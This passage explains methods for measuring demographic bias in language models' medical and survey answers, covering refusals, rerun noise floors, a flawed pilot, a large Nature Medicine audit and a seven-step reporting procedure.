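Refusals make groups and models harder to compare because they tend to occur on the most sensitive questions. Llama 3.1 8B always refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. Counting a refusal as a repeated answer would make these models look perfectly consistent on those questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad left out those combinations of model and question.

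Rewording a question to avoid refusals can change the result. AceGPT had sometimes refused the survey's original question, which asks how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. The median ratio was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the original.

In a bias audit, dropping refusals can hide differences in how often each group gets an answer. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate and stating whether the other results include refusals.

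### What a small pilot can suggest

The pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily a few cases can produce an apparent bias. The table gives the pilot's full results for the four vignettes, compared with a reference patient.

| Description | Decisions that differed from the reference, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 5 |
| Different eye colour | 2 |
| Invented nationality | 1 |
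| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 |
| White man with private insurance and limited English | 4 |
| Black man with private insurance | 3 |
| White woman with private insurance | 1 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 |

Six of the 24 decisions changed for the Black woman on Medicaid (US public health insurance for people with low incomes), one more than when the identical prompt was repeated. Without that comparison, a reader could take the six changes as evidence of bias. Even if the 24 decisions were independent, the 95% intervals would be 12% to 45% for the Black woman and 9% to 40% for the identical prompt. The real uncertainty is larger because the decisions came from only four vignettes.

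Two results still looked unusual. The advice to be cautious with controlled substances changed in three of the four vignettes for both the Black woman on Medicaid and the man with limited English. At the 17.9% floor that the team later measured for this action, chance would produce three or more changes in four vignettes only 2% of the time. But the floor was uncertain, and across its interval this probability ranges from 0.1% to 7.6%. The two results also share the same four reference runs, so an unusual reference run could have contributed to both.

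The reference prompt included an extra explanation that the patients were synthetic. This invalidated both results, because the explanation came at the prescribing step and could have changed the advice. It also affected the count of five for the "identical" prompt. The team has not reported a new pilot with matching prompts, so nobody knows whether the explanation caused the changes.

Their software now sends the same instruction whenever it repeats a request. Evaluators can catch such errors by saving every prompt exactly as the model received it and having a program check that two versions differ only in the intended words. A pilot helps evaluators find these faults and estimate variance, but they shouldn't treat its group differences as findings.

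### How stable averages can hide frequent flips

A much larger audit, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*), found systematic differences. It tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

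Because it has more cases, such an audit can detect shifts that a pilot can't. Suppose two runs of the same prompt disagree on 20% of cases. If the evaluator runs each of two versions of every case once, the difference in their rates of "yes" has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with four cases and 1.4 points with 1,000. A shift of five points would be undetectable in the pilot but 3.5 standard errors from zero in the audit.

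When Omar and colleagues reran 100 of the cases, the overall results stayed stable, but individual recommendations may still have changed. For example, a model might always say yes to 30 of 100 cases, always say no to another 30, and be equally likely to say either for the remaining 40. Five repetitions might give 48, 53, 50, 46 and 51 yes answers, which are not significantly different. Yet the model's answers would differ on about 20 cases between any two repetitions, with roughly ten changing in each direction.

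A test that compares the totals isn't designed to detect those flips, because as long as the system stays the same, every repetition has the same expected total, whether the floor is 2% or 40%. A significant difference would be a sign of drift. The five repetitions can still be used to estimate the floor, because they give ten pairs of answers for each case.

The lack of a rerun noise floor doesn't undermine the average differences between groups, since rerun noise shouldn't consistently favour the same groups in all nine models. A claim about how often a label changes an individual patient's care would need that floor. Even with one, we couldn't tell whether the models responded to the groups or to the wording of the labels.

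### A reporting procedure

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose four steps for reporting flip rates, covering repeated runs in random order, a separate noise floor for each action, signed tests, and the decoding configuration. The longer procedure below adds Yang and colleagues' paraphrase baseline and the handling of refusals.

1. Before running anything, write down the outcomes, the exact words of each group cue, the tests and the smallest effect that matters. State which differences would be appropriate. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, accept more referrals for patients with limited English but never a difference in pain treatment based on insurance.
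2. Run every version of each case several times, in random order and in separate conversations. Save the full prompts, the outputs and the time of each call.
3. Report the rerun floor for each outcome under both versions, not just a pooled figure.
4. Describe the paraphrases, including who or what wrote them, how much text they changed, how people checked their meaning, and how many failed. Report the paraphrase floor for each outcome too.
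5. Put each flip rate beside these floors. Then give the signed effect with its confidence interval, compared with both the original prompt and the paraphrases.
6. Report refusals and unreadable answers separately for each group.
7. State the model version, provider, dates, temperature and other settings, and use the same configuration as the deployed system. If some settings are unknown, say so.

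The results then support different claims, each limited to the cues, cases and configuration in the audit:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Flip rate close to the average of the two rerun floors, with a wide interval for the signed effect | No conclusion about bias |
| Interval for the signed effect entirely within a margin chosen in advance | The cue has at most a small average effect |
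| Signed effect compared with the original prompt, but no comparison with paraphrases | The edit moves answers in one direction, possibly because of its wording |
| Signed effect compared with both the original prompt and the paraphrases | The cue moves answers in one direction by more than these paraphrases do |
| Change above the rerun floor but not clearly above the paraphrase floor | The edit changes answers, but there is no evidence of special sensitivity to the group |
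| Change above both floors without a signed effect | The cue changes individual answers, perhaps in opposite directions for different cases |
| Similar average answers but a clearly higher rerun floor for one group | The model is less consistent with that group |
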